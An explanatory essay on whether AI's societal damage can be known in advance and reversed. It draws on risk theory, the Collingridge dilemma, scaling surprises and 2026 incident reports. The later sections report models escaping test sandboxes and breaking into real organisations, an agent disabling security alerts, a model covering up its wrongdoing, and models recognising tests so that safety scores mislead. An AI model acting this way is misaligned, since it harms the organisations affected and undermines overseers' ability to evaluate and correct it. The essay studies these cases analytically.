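# Can the damage AI does to society be known in advance, and can it be undone?

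## What it means to know the damage in advance

Societal damage from artificial intelligence (AI) is harm to many people or to institutions they share. Examples include lost livelihoods, weakened public knowledge and mass casualties. It differs only in scale from harm to one user, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, counts harms to individuals as societal once they are widespread enough.

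People who build AI and their critics often make two claims about this damage. The first is that nobody, including developers, can know its extent beforehand. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues more generally that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do, or accurately forecast the harm to third parties. The second claim is that some of the damage may be permanent. Either claim could be true without the other. A society might foresee a permanent harm and go ahead anyway, or fail to foresee a harm that it then repairs within a month. The worrying case is a harm that is both unforeseen and irreparable.

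### Four things a person might want to know

Someone who asks about future damage might want to know which harms are possible, how likely each one is, how large it would be, and when it would come. The first three questions are the ones with which Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk. They wrote it as a set of triplets,

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}$$

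where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage it would do. They objected to the common habit of multiplying probability by damage. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of a single death both come to one expected death, and hardly anyone would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick instead put the scenarios in order of damage and added up the probabilities from the worst end. The result is a curve that gives, for any level of damage, the chance of damage at least that bad. "The extent of the damage" has no better exact meaning than this curve. A person who can only name scenarios has a list, which is much less.

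The triplets do not include timing, which matters a great deal here. If a tenth of all jobs disappear over forty years, retirement absorbs much of the loss, but it cannot do so if they disappear over four.

Job loss shows how a person can know what kind of harm to expect while knowing little about its extent. Software that does paid work cheaply may plainly put people out of work, but it is harder to predict how many, how soon and by what route. *TASRA* illustrates its categories with invented stories, and joblessness has a different cause in several of them. In one, firms that keep human workers fall behind automated rivals until nearly every firm has automated or closed; most people who lose their jobs get generous severance, and average quality of life at first goes up. In another, employers screen applicants with an algorithm that predicts arrests. The people it flags cannot find work,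 some of them steal, and the resulting arrests feed back into the predictions. In a third, a chatbot for people under stress does well in a six-month trial and then spreads to more than half of people in their twenties. It gives the same advice to whole circles of friends, who quit their jobs or their studies together.

Invented stories are not evidence of how likely a harm is, but they show that the word "unemployment" doesn't specify who bears the loss, how bad it is, or whether anyone pays compensation. The chatbot's trial results could have been perfectly accurate and still not have revealed the damage, because the trial had not recruited groups of friends.

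### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

People use "uncertain" for several states of knowledge. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter in a study of hazards from 1896 to 2000, separates three of them. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and their odds. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible outcomes but lack an adequate basis for estimating the odds. Under *ignorance*, there are outcomes they have not thought of. A hazard can move from one state to another as people's knowledge changes. The agency's *Conclusions* classes the cancer mesothelioma as a matter of ignorance for asbestos users before 1959, and asbestos disease as a matter of risk from 1965.

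As an example of risk from AI, suppose a welfare office uses software to flag fraudulent claims, and audits show that it wrongly flags 2 of every 100 honest claimants. Among a million honest claimants, the office should expect about 20,000 false accusations, as long as the software and the claimants stay much the same as in the audits. The share of jobs that AI will eliminate over twenty years is a case of uncertainty. It could be anywhere from almost none to most, and there is no series of comparable events from which to calculate the odds.

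Ignorance of a harm is harder to illustrate, because anyone who can name the harm has already thought of it. *TASRA* uses a fictional example, an email assistant that suggests replies and privately explains each one. Users accept more suggestions when the explanations make them nervous about offending someone. The software learns from what users accept, so it makes them more nervous. Years pass before anyone notices that a large part of the population has become distrustful. The makers had measured how much people used the product but had never asked how people felt about their email.

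Not everyone accepts the distinction between risk and uncertainty. For Kaplan and Garrick, a probability is a measure of confidence, which people can calibrate with a lottery. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 means the confidence one has that a blind draw will give 632 or less. People can then use the same scale for an event that will happen only once. On this view, people who lack data have only probability to work with. To account for their own ignorance, Kaplan and Garrick added a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and asked what probability it deserves, given the evidence, including the fact that nothing in it has happened yet.

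This works well for estimating the probability of damage, but less well for estimating its size. An "other" scenario has no description, so nobody has much basis for estimating how much damage it would do, and the bad end of the curve stays blank. When a technology is new, the fact that nothing like that has happened yet is also evidence from only a short period.

The European Environment Agency distinguishes ignorance among decision-makers, when someone else in society has the relevant knowledge, from ignorance throughout society. It found the first kind in most of the historical cases it studied. The phrase "even the developers cannot know" could describe either kind. If labour economists or schoolteachers can see a harm that an AI company cannot, the remedy is better communication. If nobody can see it, the agency recommends research and more diverse and adaptable technologies.

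Some writers go further and argue that research will never close the gap. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats uncertainty as a structural feature of complex systems, including AI in society. This argument rests on the general character of such systems, so it doesn't apply equally well to every effect. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article mainly about environmental hazards, points out that new technologies often do harm in old and well-understood ways, such as through the energy they use and the waste they leave. An engineer can estimate the electricity demand of a planned data centre without knowing how the models inside it will affect politics. The claim that nobody can know the extent of the damage is therefore too strong for some kinds of damage and remains in dispute for the others.

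### Irreversible harm and uncontrollable processes

Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo, or that would take an unrealistic amount of time or resources to undo. An uncontrollable process is one that nobody can stop or steer, whether or not people could later repair its effects. Warnings about AI often mention both, but either can occur without the other.

Diethylstilboestrol (DES) was a synthetic oestrogen that doctors once gave to pregnant women. According to the European Environment Agency, its effects on the next generation came as a complete surprise. Doctors could easily stop prescribing the drug, but that did not help the people it had already harmed in the womb.

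The "flash crash" of 2010 was the opposite case. Share-trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and, according to *TASRA*, took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. Nobody was in control during the crash, but people then intervened and reversed the damage. This is a mild example, because the loss of control was brief and a share price is easier to restore than a person's health.

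*TASRA*'s story about automated firms has both features. The firms come to trade mainly with each other while also supplying people's basic needs, and by the time the harm is clear, even the best outcome is a shutdown followed by decades of economic dislocation. In that version people can still turn the machines off, but no longer without unbearable hardship.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Loss of control through dependence is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people need both information about them and the power to change the technology. Early on, people can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes the book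 on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts the main example from Collingridge's book. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have anticipated air pollution from traffic or the problems with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see these effects, but change is hard.

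Society loses the power to change a technology mainly because technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling draw further causes from Collingridge's work. Competing firms or states race to perfect one design and stop looking at alternatives. Experts with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism. Large installations with long lead times are expensive to abandon. Forecasts can also contribute, through what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners expect demand to grow and build generously to meet it, and consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, so the forecast comes true partly because planners acted on it.

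Recent writers have applied these ideas to AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) observes that generative AI has spread faster than policy, and that many risks become apparent only after wide deployment. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that companies and public bodies keep deploying AI in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings, where people may recognise the bad consequences only after serious harm. If that is right, AI may be in a worse position than the car, which went through a long period when it was still easy to change. Both halves of the dilemma can apply at once when a product reaches a mass public so quickly that it becomes hard to withdraw before its effects are clear.

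Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless. He had little faith in prediction, so he advised people to make decisions they could easily correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage and is cheap to fix. This favours many small units over a few huge ones, low fixed costs over heavy investment, and keeping several technical options open. Collingridge admitted that such flexibility is usually expensive, for instance because small units give up economies of scale.

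Croy objected that someone has to decide how much to spend on flexibility, and that this depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody can predict. An engineer in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. Collingridge answered that one can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with the world. Croy replied that the spending still has to be justified, which requires some degree of prediction. He thought people can usually predict enough, since a forecaster in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could about the petrol car. His own, more modest advice was to include some corrigible options among those under development.

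Croy is right about the drawbacks, but Collingridge's defence still holds for the narrower purpose of telling in advance whether a mistake would last. The European Environment Agency makes a similar point about artificial chemicals such as polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs). Enough was known at the outset about how long they persist and how far they spread for regulators to infer that any problem would take many years to go away. The stress chatbot in *TASRA*'s story is open-source software that people can download and run offline. Its makers could have known before release that they couldn't recall the copies, even if they had no idea what harm the copies might do.

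The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites civil aviation and nuclear power as fields where people managed possible failures well despite understanding them poorly, because the danger was confined to a limited number of facilities or standard designs, with competent operators and several layers of safeguards. The article places AI among the weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many different activities and both knowledge and control are hard to achieve. In the article's successful cases, regulation mostly lagged behind the damage and then caught up, which counts as success only if the damage does not become irreversible in the meantime.

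Whether the damage can be known in advance and whether it can be undone are questions that need different evidence. For the first, theory can suggest which social effects are predictable even in principle. Developers' statements and tests show what they know before release, and forecasts scored against outcomes show whether anyone predicts better than by guessing. Measurements taken since AI came into use show how large the effects have been so far and how long they took to become visible.

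The power half of the question requires evidence about what people can still change. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) proposes a demanding test for institutions that use AI. An institution passes if one can trace a specific, well-supported complaint to a named decision-maker who responded to it and, where the complaint warranted it, changed a contract or a practice. An advisory panel whose findings never reach the people in charge of deployment fails this test. Studies of how harms become permanent also help answer this half. The history of earlier technologies bears on both halves, because it lets us compare what people knew, when they knew it and what they managed to repair. Economic models also bear on both, but they take the chance of harm and the cost of reversal as inputs and use them to calculate when waiting would be worthwhile.

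## Why effects on society are harder to predict than the technology

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do, such as the score they will reach on a test. An impact forecast is a prediction of what AI will do to the world, such as how many people it will put out of work. Every impact forecast includes a capability forecast and several estimates about people. The theoretical case for pessimism about predicting impacts rests largely on those estimates about people.

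### A chain of four estimates

How much an AI system harms society depends on what it can do, who uses it and for what, how other people and firms respond, and the combined effect of those responses. Developers know most about what the system can do, because they can test it before release. They learn how people use it mainly afterward. Customers, rival firms and governments decide how to respond.

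Suppose a country has a million call-centre workers, and its government wants to know how many of them a new AI system will leave without work. Its analysts estimate that the system can handle 40% of calls and that the firms which buy it will account for half of all calls. They expect these firms to turn half of the saved labour into job cuts and use the rest to answer calls faster. They also expect half of the people laid off to find no other job.

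$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 50{,}000$$

Now suppose each of the four shares could be wrong by a factor of two. If all four are too low, the true figure is sixteen times larger, or 800,000. If all four are too high, it is 3,125. Errors seldom line up like that, and independent ones partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale multiplication becomes addition, and the usual size of four independent errors together is

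$$\sqrt{4 \times (\log 2)^2} = 2\log 2 = \log 4$$

That makes the typical error about fourfold, which here means somewhere between 12,500 and 200,000 people. (The sixteenfold figure treats a factor of two as the most that each estimate can be off, and the fourfold figure treats it as the usual error.)

Perfect knowledge of the technology would reduce the error only modestly. If the developer could guarantee the 40%, the other three estimates would still be uncertain, and the typical error would fall from a factor of 4 to $2^{\sqrt{3}}$, or about 3.3. The errors may also be correlated. Analysts who underrate the system will probably also underestimate how many firms buy it, which pushes the result towards the sixteenfold case. The calculation also assumes that the analysts have chosen the right chain. It would miss the main harm if that turned out to be fraudsters using the same software to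 imitate people's relatives.

### Abilities that nobody planned

Even the estimate that developers make best, of a model's overall performance, has a weak point. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022), has become the standard account of it. A language model learns by predicting text, and researchers call its average error the loss. As developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in the right proportions, the loss falls along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The line held over several orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate roughly how well a larger model would perform overall before paying to train it.

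Particular skills did not improve as smoothly as average performance. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in several sizes, and versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion version 80%. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on a broad multiple-choice exam, where guessing would give 25%. The 280-billion version scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues explained that any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly. For the same reason, a day's weather is harder to predict than a season's average.

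Researchers have argued about these jumps ever since. Wei and colleagues called them emergent abilities in 2022 and listed 137, according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might come from how researchers score the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing scores jump while the underlying probabilities improve steadily. If an answer has ten parts and counts only when all ten are right, a model that gets each part right half the time scores 0.1%. At 90% per part it scores 35%, and at 98% it scores 82%.

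If that is the whole explanation, a developer who tracked the parts could predict the jump. The jump would still matter to everyone else, because a program for breaking into a bank does nothing until every part works.

The choice of measure is probably not the whole explanation for sudden jumps in ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues taught hundreds of small models addition and tested them on longer sums than any in training. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that had not, even under a smooth measure of error. The chance of success mostly rose gradually with size. A developer planning a single expensive training run could therefore give only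 the odds that a skill would appear. Because repeating full-size runs costs too much, the study used small models and partly reset models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody knows how far the result applies to the largest systems.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, fell or showed no trend as the models got better at predicting text. Two research teams had ten tasks in common, and their results showed different trends on three of them. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may fix some of these problems.

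Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported a more hopeful result in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They estimated what the best models achieve with a given amount of training computation, rather than predicting each model's performance. They drew a curve that 98% of models should fall below, then checked it against models released in the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share below the curve was within two percentage points of the target, but in mathematics newer models kept scoring above the curve. This is good evidence for short-range forecasts about models of a familiar size. It is little evidence about the next large increase in size, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out models larger than those they had fitted.

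Something close to the 2022 pattern happened again in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview reports that early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities. Testing then showed a leap in hacking skill, including the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes the danger to general improvements rather than special training in hacking. Although the skill was unplanned, Anthropic found it before general release and restricted access as a result.

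### What people do with an ability

Knowing what a model can do is not enough to predict its effects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls this the evaluation gap. It warns that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk" (quoted in Computer Weekly).

Effects on society are harder to predict partly because people use the technology in ways its makers did not intend. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, adapted GPT-3 for storytelling. Ganguli and colleagues recount that players found inputs that would get it to discuss anything, which gave them access to the full model through the game. *Algorithmic Black Swans*, a law-review article (Kolt, 2024), describes how researchers took software meant for discovering drugs and had it look for poisons instead.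 In under six hours, it had designed the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons.

Kolt also describes how Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT within a week of the chatbot's release in November 2022. The answers looked reliable but were often wrong, and people could produce them far faster than the site could check them. Even if OpenAI had measured the chatbot's error rate exactly, it could not have foreseen this without also knowing how many people would paste answers into the forum and how many answers the forum could check.

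When many systems interact, they create effects that no test of a single system can show. Suppose twenty employers screen applicants with software that wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates. If each employer uses a different program and the programs make unrelated mistakes, almost every good candidate will get past some of them, because the chance of twenty wrongful rejections is $0.1^{20}$. If all twenty employers use the same program and it judges a person the same way each time, one good candidate in ten cannot get a job at any of them. Each program's measured error rate is 10% in both cases. In the 2010 flash crash, trading programs also caused damage by reacting to one another.

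### Forecasts that change the outcome

A public forecast of harm can alter the harm, because people hear it and act. Suppose 10,000 translators will lose their work to AI if nobody says anything, and that for every two job losses an agency forecasts, one translator retrains in time. If the agency forecasts $F$ losses, the actual number is

$$10{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2}F$$

An agency that announces 10,000 will see 5,000 and look foolish. If it understands the reaction, it can announce about 6,667 and be right.

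Sometimes no such number exists. Suppose instead that 10,000 people will lose their work unless parliament restricts the software, which would hold the losses to 1,000, and that parliament will restrict it only if the forecast exceeds 6,000. Any forecast above 6,000 will then be too high and any other forecast will be too low, so the agency cannot publish a true forecast even if it knows everything about the software and about parliament.

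Acting on a warning makes it harder to check whether the warning was right. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could speed up cyberattacks if it were broadly available, so it offered the model only to partners for defensive work. Nobody can now observe what a general release that April would have done, or check the judgement against it.

Forecasts can also bring about what they predict, as in Collingridge's hedging circle. Ganguli and colleagues argue that the predictable fall in loss makes investment in large models less risky. Companies therefore build more of them, and their spending produces the improvement that was forecast. It also speeds up the emergence of skills that nobody can predict.

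### Events missing from past data

Kolt takes the term "black swan" in his article's title from Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk. Taleb used it for an event that past experience gives no reason to expect, that has extreme consequences, and that people afterwards explain as if it had been predictable. Kolt applies the term to large-scale harm from the wide adoption of unsafe AI, such as automated systems that manipulate what people read or destabilise political institutions. He argues that these risks are hard to predict because AI progress is sudden and uneven, and that proposed regulation deals mainly with more immediate harms. He still wants regulators to prepare for extreme events, and his guiding principles include anticipation, diversification and experimentation.

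A few years without an AI catastrophe can rule out very little. Suppose some kind of AI catastrophe has the same chance $p$ of happening each year, independently of other years. The chance of seeing none in the four years after ChatGPT's release is then $(1-p)^4$. That is 96% if the yearly chance is 1%, so four years without a catastrophe would be expected. It is still 5% if the yearly chance is 53%. By the usual statistical standard, the record alone therefore cannot exclude a catastrophe that was more likely than not in any given year, though other evidence might. Assuming a constant chance also makes the record seem more informative than it is, because the systems in use today are far more capable than those of 2022.

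The term "black swan" is hard to apply consistently, however. One of Kolt's examples from outside AI is the Covid-19 pandemic, though he notes that Taleb himself objected to calling it a black swan. People can already be worried about an event that is missing from the data.

### Who has a reason to look

Kolt and the researcher Sunayana Rane both think that weak incentives cause some of the ignorance about AI's effects on society. Kolt argues that a company that builds AI has limited reason to install safeguards against harm spread thinly across society, because it does not pay for that harm.

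Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* starts from negligence law, which generally holds people responsible only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. People foresee one another's behaviour by imagining what others think and want. This fails with AI, which can sound human while working quite differently. Rane cites an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. Rane also cites a vending machine that Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of, which Claude stocked with tungsten cubes. A customer could not be expected to guess such behaviour. The developer could find many of these problems, since it has the model, the computing power and the expertise, but it has little reason to search thoroughly for dangers and even less to publish what it finds. The paradox is that those best able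 to foresee the harm have the least incentive to do so. The legal test may even reward a company for not looking, because a thorough investigation creates evidence that the company could have foreseen the harm.

Rane proposes reversing the burden of proof. Courts would presume that AI behaves unpredictably and that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously hurt people. A developer could rebut the presumption with published analyses of the model's behaviour, independent tests, and data that others can check.

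Rane overstates how secretive the companies are when she writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish any tests of how their systems could go wrong. Anthropic published a document of more than 240 pages on Mythos Preview, which includes cases in which the model covered up its own wrongdoing. Companies can still be secretive, because those that publish voluntarily also decide what to leave out. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the review by Bengio and colleagues, notes that developers often keep control of key information.

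Better incentives would improve some estimates more than others. Rane is concerned with how models behave, and developers also have records of how customers use them. If disclosure removed all uncertainty about both in the call-centre example, the typical error would drop from a factor of 4 to a factor of $2^{\sqrt{2}}$, or about 2.7. The remaining error comes from uncertainty about how firms and workers respond, and developers have no records of that.

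### Why totals may be predictable anyway

A forecaster can often predict a total without predicting its parts, so the case so far is weaker than it seems. Insurers rely on this. Suppose each of a million drivers has a 5% chance of making a claim this year, independently of the others. The insurer can't tell which drivers will claim, but it can expect 50,000 claims with a standard deviation of only 218, or 0.4%. Ganguli and colleagues similarly found that a model's overall loss is predictable even though its individual skills are not.

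A forecaster may not need the four-link chain. Economists can project unemployment from how it has moved before, without modelling any particular product. Limits also help, since the call-centre system cannot put more than a million call-centre workers out of work. A rough estimate is often good enough. A minister who is told to expect between 12,500 and 200,000 job losses knows to fund retraining on the scale of a large town, and not to plan for five million.

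The insurer's precision depends on the drivers having separate accidents, however. If $n$ drivers each have a chance $p$ of a claim, and any two claims have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

With a correlation of just 0.01, which a hard winter might cause, it rises from 218 to about 21,800, or 44% of the expected total, and having more customers no longer helps much. AI has effects of both kinds. When thousands of small firms decide independently whether to buy a product, many of the errors in predicting their decisions will cancel out. When millions of people rely on a few models, one fault affects all of them at once, as with the shared hiring software. The argument from totals is therefore strong for gradual effects that come from many separate decisions, but weak for sudden failures with a common cause.

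People also named many of these harms well in advance. Kolt's own footnotes list three broad studies of the risks of language models from 2021, all published before ChatGPT existed, and an economist's paper from the same year called *Harms of AI*. A law-review article on the dangers of scoring people by algorithm dates from 2014. So for much of the damage now under discussion, society as a whole was not in a state of ignorance. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, though, these writers supplied only the scenarios. To judge how much such foresight is worth, one would also have to count the warnings that did not come true.

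## What developers say they can foresee, and what their tests have missed

Developers have issued their own warnings, and some admit that they cannot predict where their work will lead. They know more than anyone else about what their systems can do, so this admission seems to deserve special weight, but how much depends on whether they mean how a model will behave, how people will misuse it, or what it will do to the economy. Being unable to predict one of these is not evidence that they cannot predict the others.

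### What the warnings call unpredictable

The best-known wording comes from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit rather than a developer. The signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, saying the companies were racing to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They called the models' behaviour unpredictable, but they assumed serious damage to society and wanted well-funded institutions to cope with "the dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause". They didn't say how large the damage would be or when it would happen.

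In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay about AI systems that help develop their successors, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark considered a stall in AI progress unlikely. The length of task that models could reliably finish had been doubling about every four months, and they thought that by 2027 models might handle work that takes a person weeks.

In their essay, Favaro and Clark were mostly uncertain about a later stage, when AI systems design and train their successors without people. They could not predict what that would mean for most people's daily lives, and found it difficult to predict the economy if human labour stopped being competitive. They were also very unsure whether such systems would stay aligned, meaning that they would keep acting as people intend. They did make forecasts for the nearer future, including that companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000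 or more.

Anthropic has had trouble measuring how AI has affected even its own work. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Favaro and Clark said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by about four, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, later studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

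These figures measure different things (code, output and the pace of progress), so they do not contradict one another. But if a company with all the records cannot determine how much AI has helped its own staff, it is believable when it says it cannot predict AI's effect on everyone else.

At an event held by the news site Axios in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go very badly with AI at 25%. Giving odds implies some knowledge of what will happen, but his figure supplies only the probability in Kaplan and Garrick's triplet. "Very badly" could mean anything from a long depression to human extinction, and without a definition or a date nobody can check the forecast.

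Amodei was more specific a year later. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes his warning of 12 September 2026 that, without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting as a swarm could become capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months. This capability forecast can be checked between March and September 2027, but it will still be hard to score, because if no swarm appears, Amodei may have been wrong or companies may have heeded his warning.

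Developers do not call misuse unforeseeable either. In the same month, Anthropic announced that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, for surveillance, and for research that could have led to biological weapons. It expected the risks to grow as models improved. Of these statements, only the June essay describes the effects on the economy and daily life as impossible to predict.

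### What a test can establish

Before releasing a model, a developer can give it thousands of trial tasks and count how often it misbehaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that this count is only a proxy for the model's behaviour in use, because nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. OpenAI uses fixed tasks to check for known faults, such as misleading users or exceeding permissions. It also monitors models during training and while its staff work with them, and it has other AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave.

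Tests are worst at catching rare faults, just as a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that none will happen. A model that fails one task in a thousand still has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent trials. A perfect score on 3,000 tasks can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a failure rate of almost one in a thousand. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it could fail nearly a thousand times a day. The calculation also assumes that customers' tasks resemble the trials, and often they don't.

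A test's design also affects its scores, which can change with details as small as the order of the answer options. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's November 2026 advice on building better tests. The company's staff wrote that when they call a model safer than its predecessor, they mean it scored better on tests someone built.

Models have also become better at recognising tests, which makes a low failure count harder to interpret. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios, using a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) that its staff had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. It also expressed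 suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic acknowledged makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The drop could come from better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

Anthropic has tried to measure this recognition by examining the model's internal workings during simulated conversations and tasks and having an AI judge score the findings. Awareness of a test seemed to influence something the model did in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

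The missing number could matter a great deal. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 3% of all tests, but never in tests it recognises. Its rate of rule-breaking in the tests it doesn't recognise is then $3/0.57$, or about 5%, if it recognises 43% of tests, and $3/0.05$, or 60%, if it recognises 95%.

Tests can also overstate how often models misbehave. OpenAI studied models that often reason about the test itself and found that they obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were useful for ranking models even though they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

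### What came to light afterwards

Several of the worst surprises of 2026 happened during testing. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations. Meta reported a similar case in August, according to ABC News.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, staff assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator, came across transcripts the search had missed, including one of a fourth incident from January. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts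 and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might have taken longer to find the fourth incident if METR had not asked for records.

The search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but this overall rate matters far less than the rate under particular conditions. The first pass flagged only about 2% of those transcripts for signs of internet access. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had internet access by design and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The two rates can't be compared directly because the models and tasks differed. Customers would need to know the rate for conditions like their own, and neither figure provides that.

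An internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending rather than during a cybersecurity test. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from government documents. The breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare. The agency's security staff first saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

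The email came 83 days after the breach. For at least 29 of those days, OpenAI knew about the breach and the Australian government did not. In the European Environment Agency's terms, this was ignorance among decision-makers rather than throughout society. The delay also matters for undoing harm, because Collingridge's advice to make correctable decisions works only if someone discovers the mistake quickly. If the agent had altered records instead of reading files, officials would have relied on the altered records for nearly three months.

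People had long anticipated this kind of behaviour. ABC News notes that in the decade after 1951, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. The developers failed to predict which model would do it, when, and to whom. That is mostly uncertainty, with some ignorance about how it would happen. In another case that OpenAI published, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Few people would have thought to test for that misunderstanding.

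### A low risk that the methods might not detect

In September 2026, the incidents led Anthropic to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low instead of very low. Anthropic said the disclosures had made it less certain.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considered it very unlikely that its models had a severe, unnoticed fault of alignment that affected their behaviour everywhere. If such a fault did exist, the company thought it only somewhat likely that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. For this worst case, then, it was relying more on the fault being absent than on being able to contain it. Anthropic also listed limitations, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

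Three METR researchers examined the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026: *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

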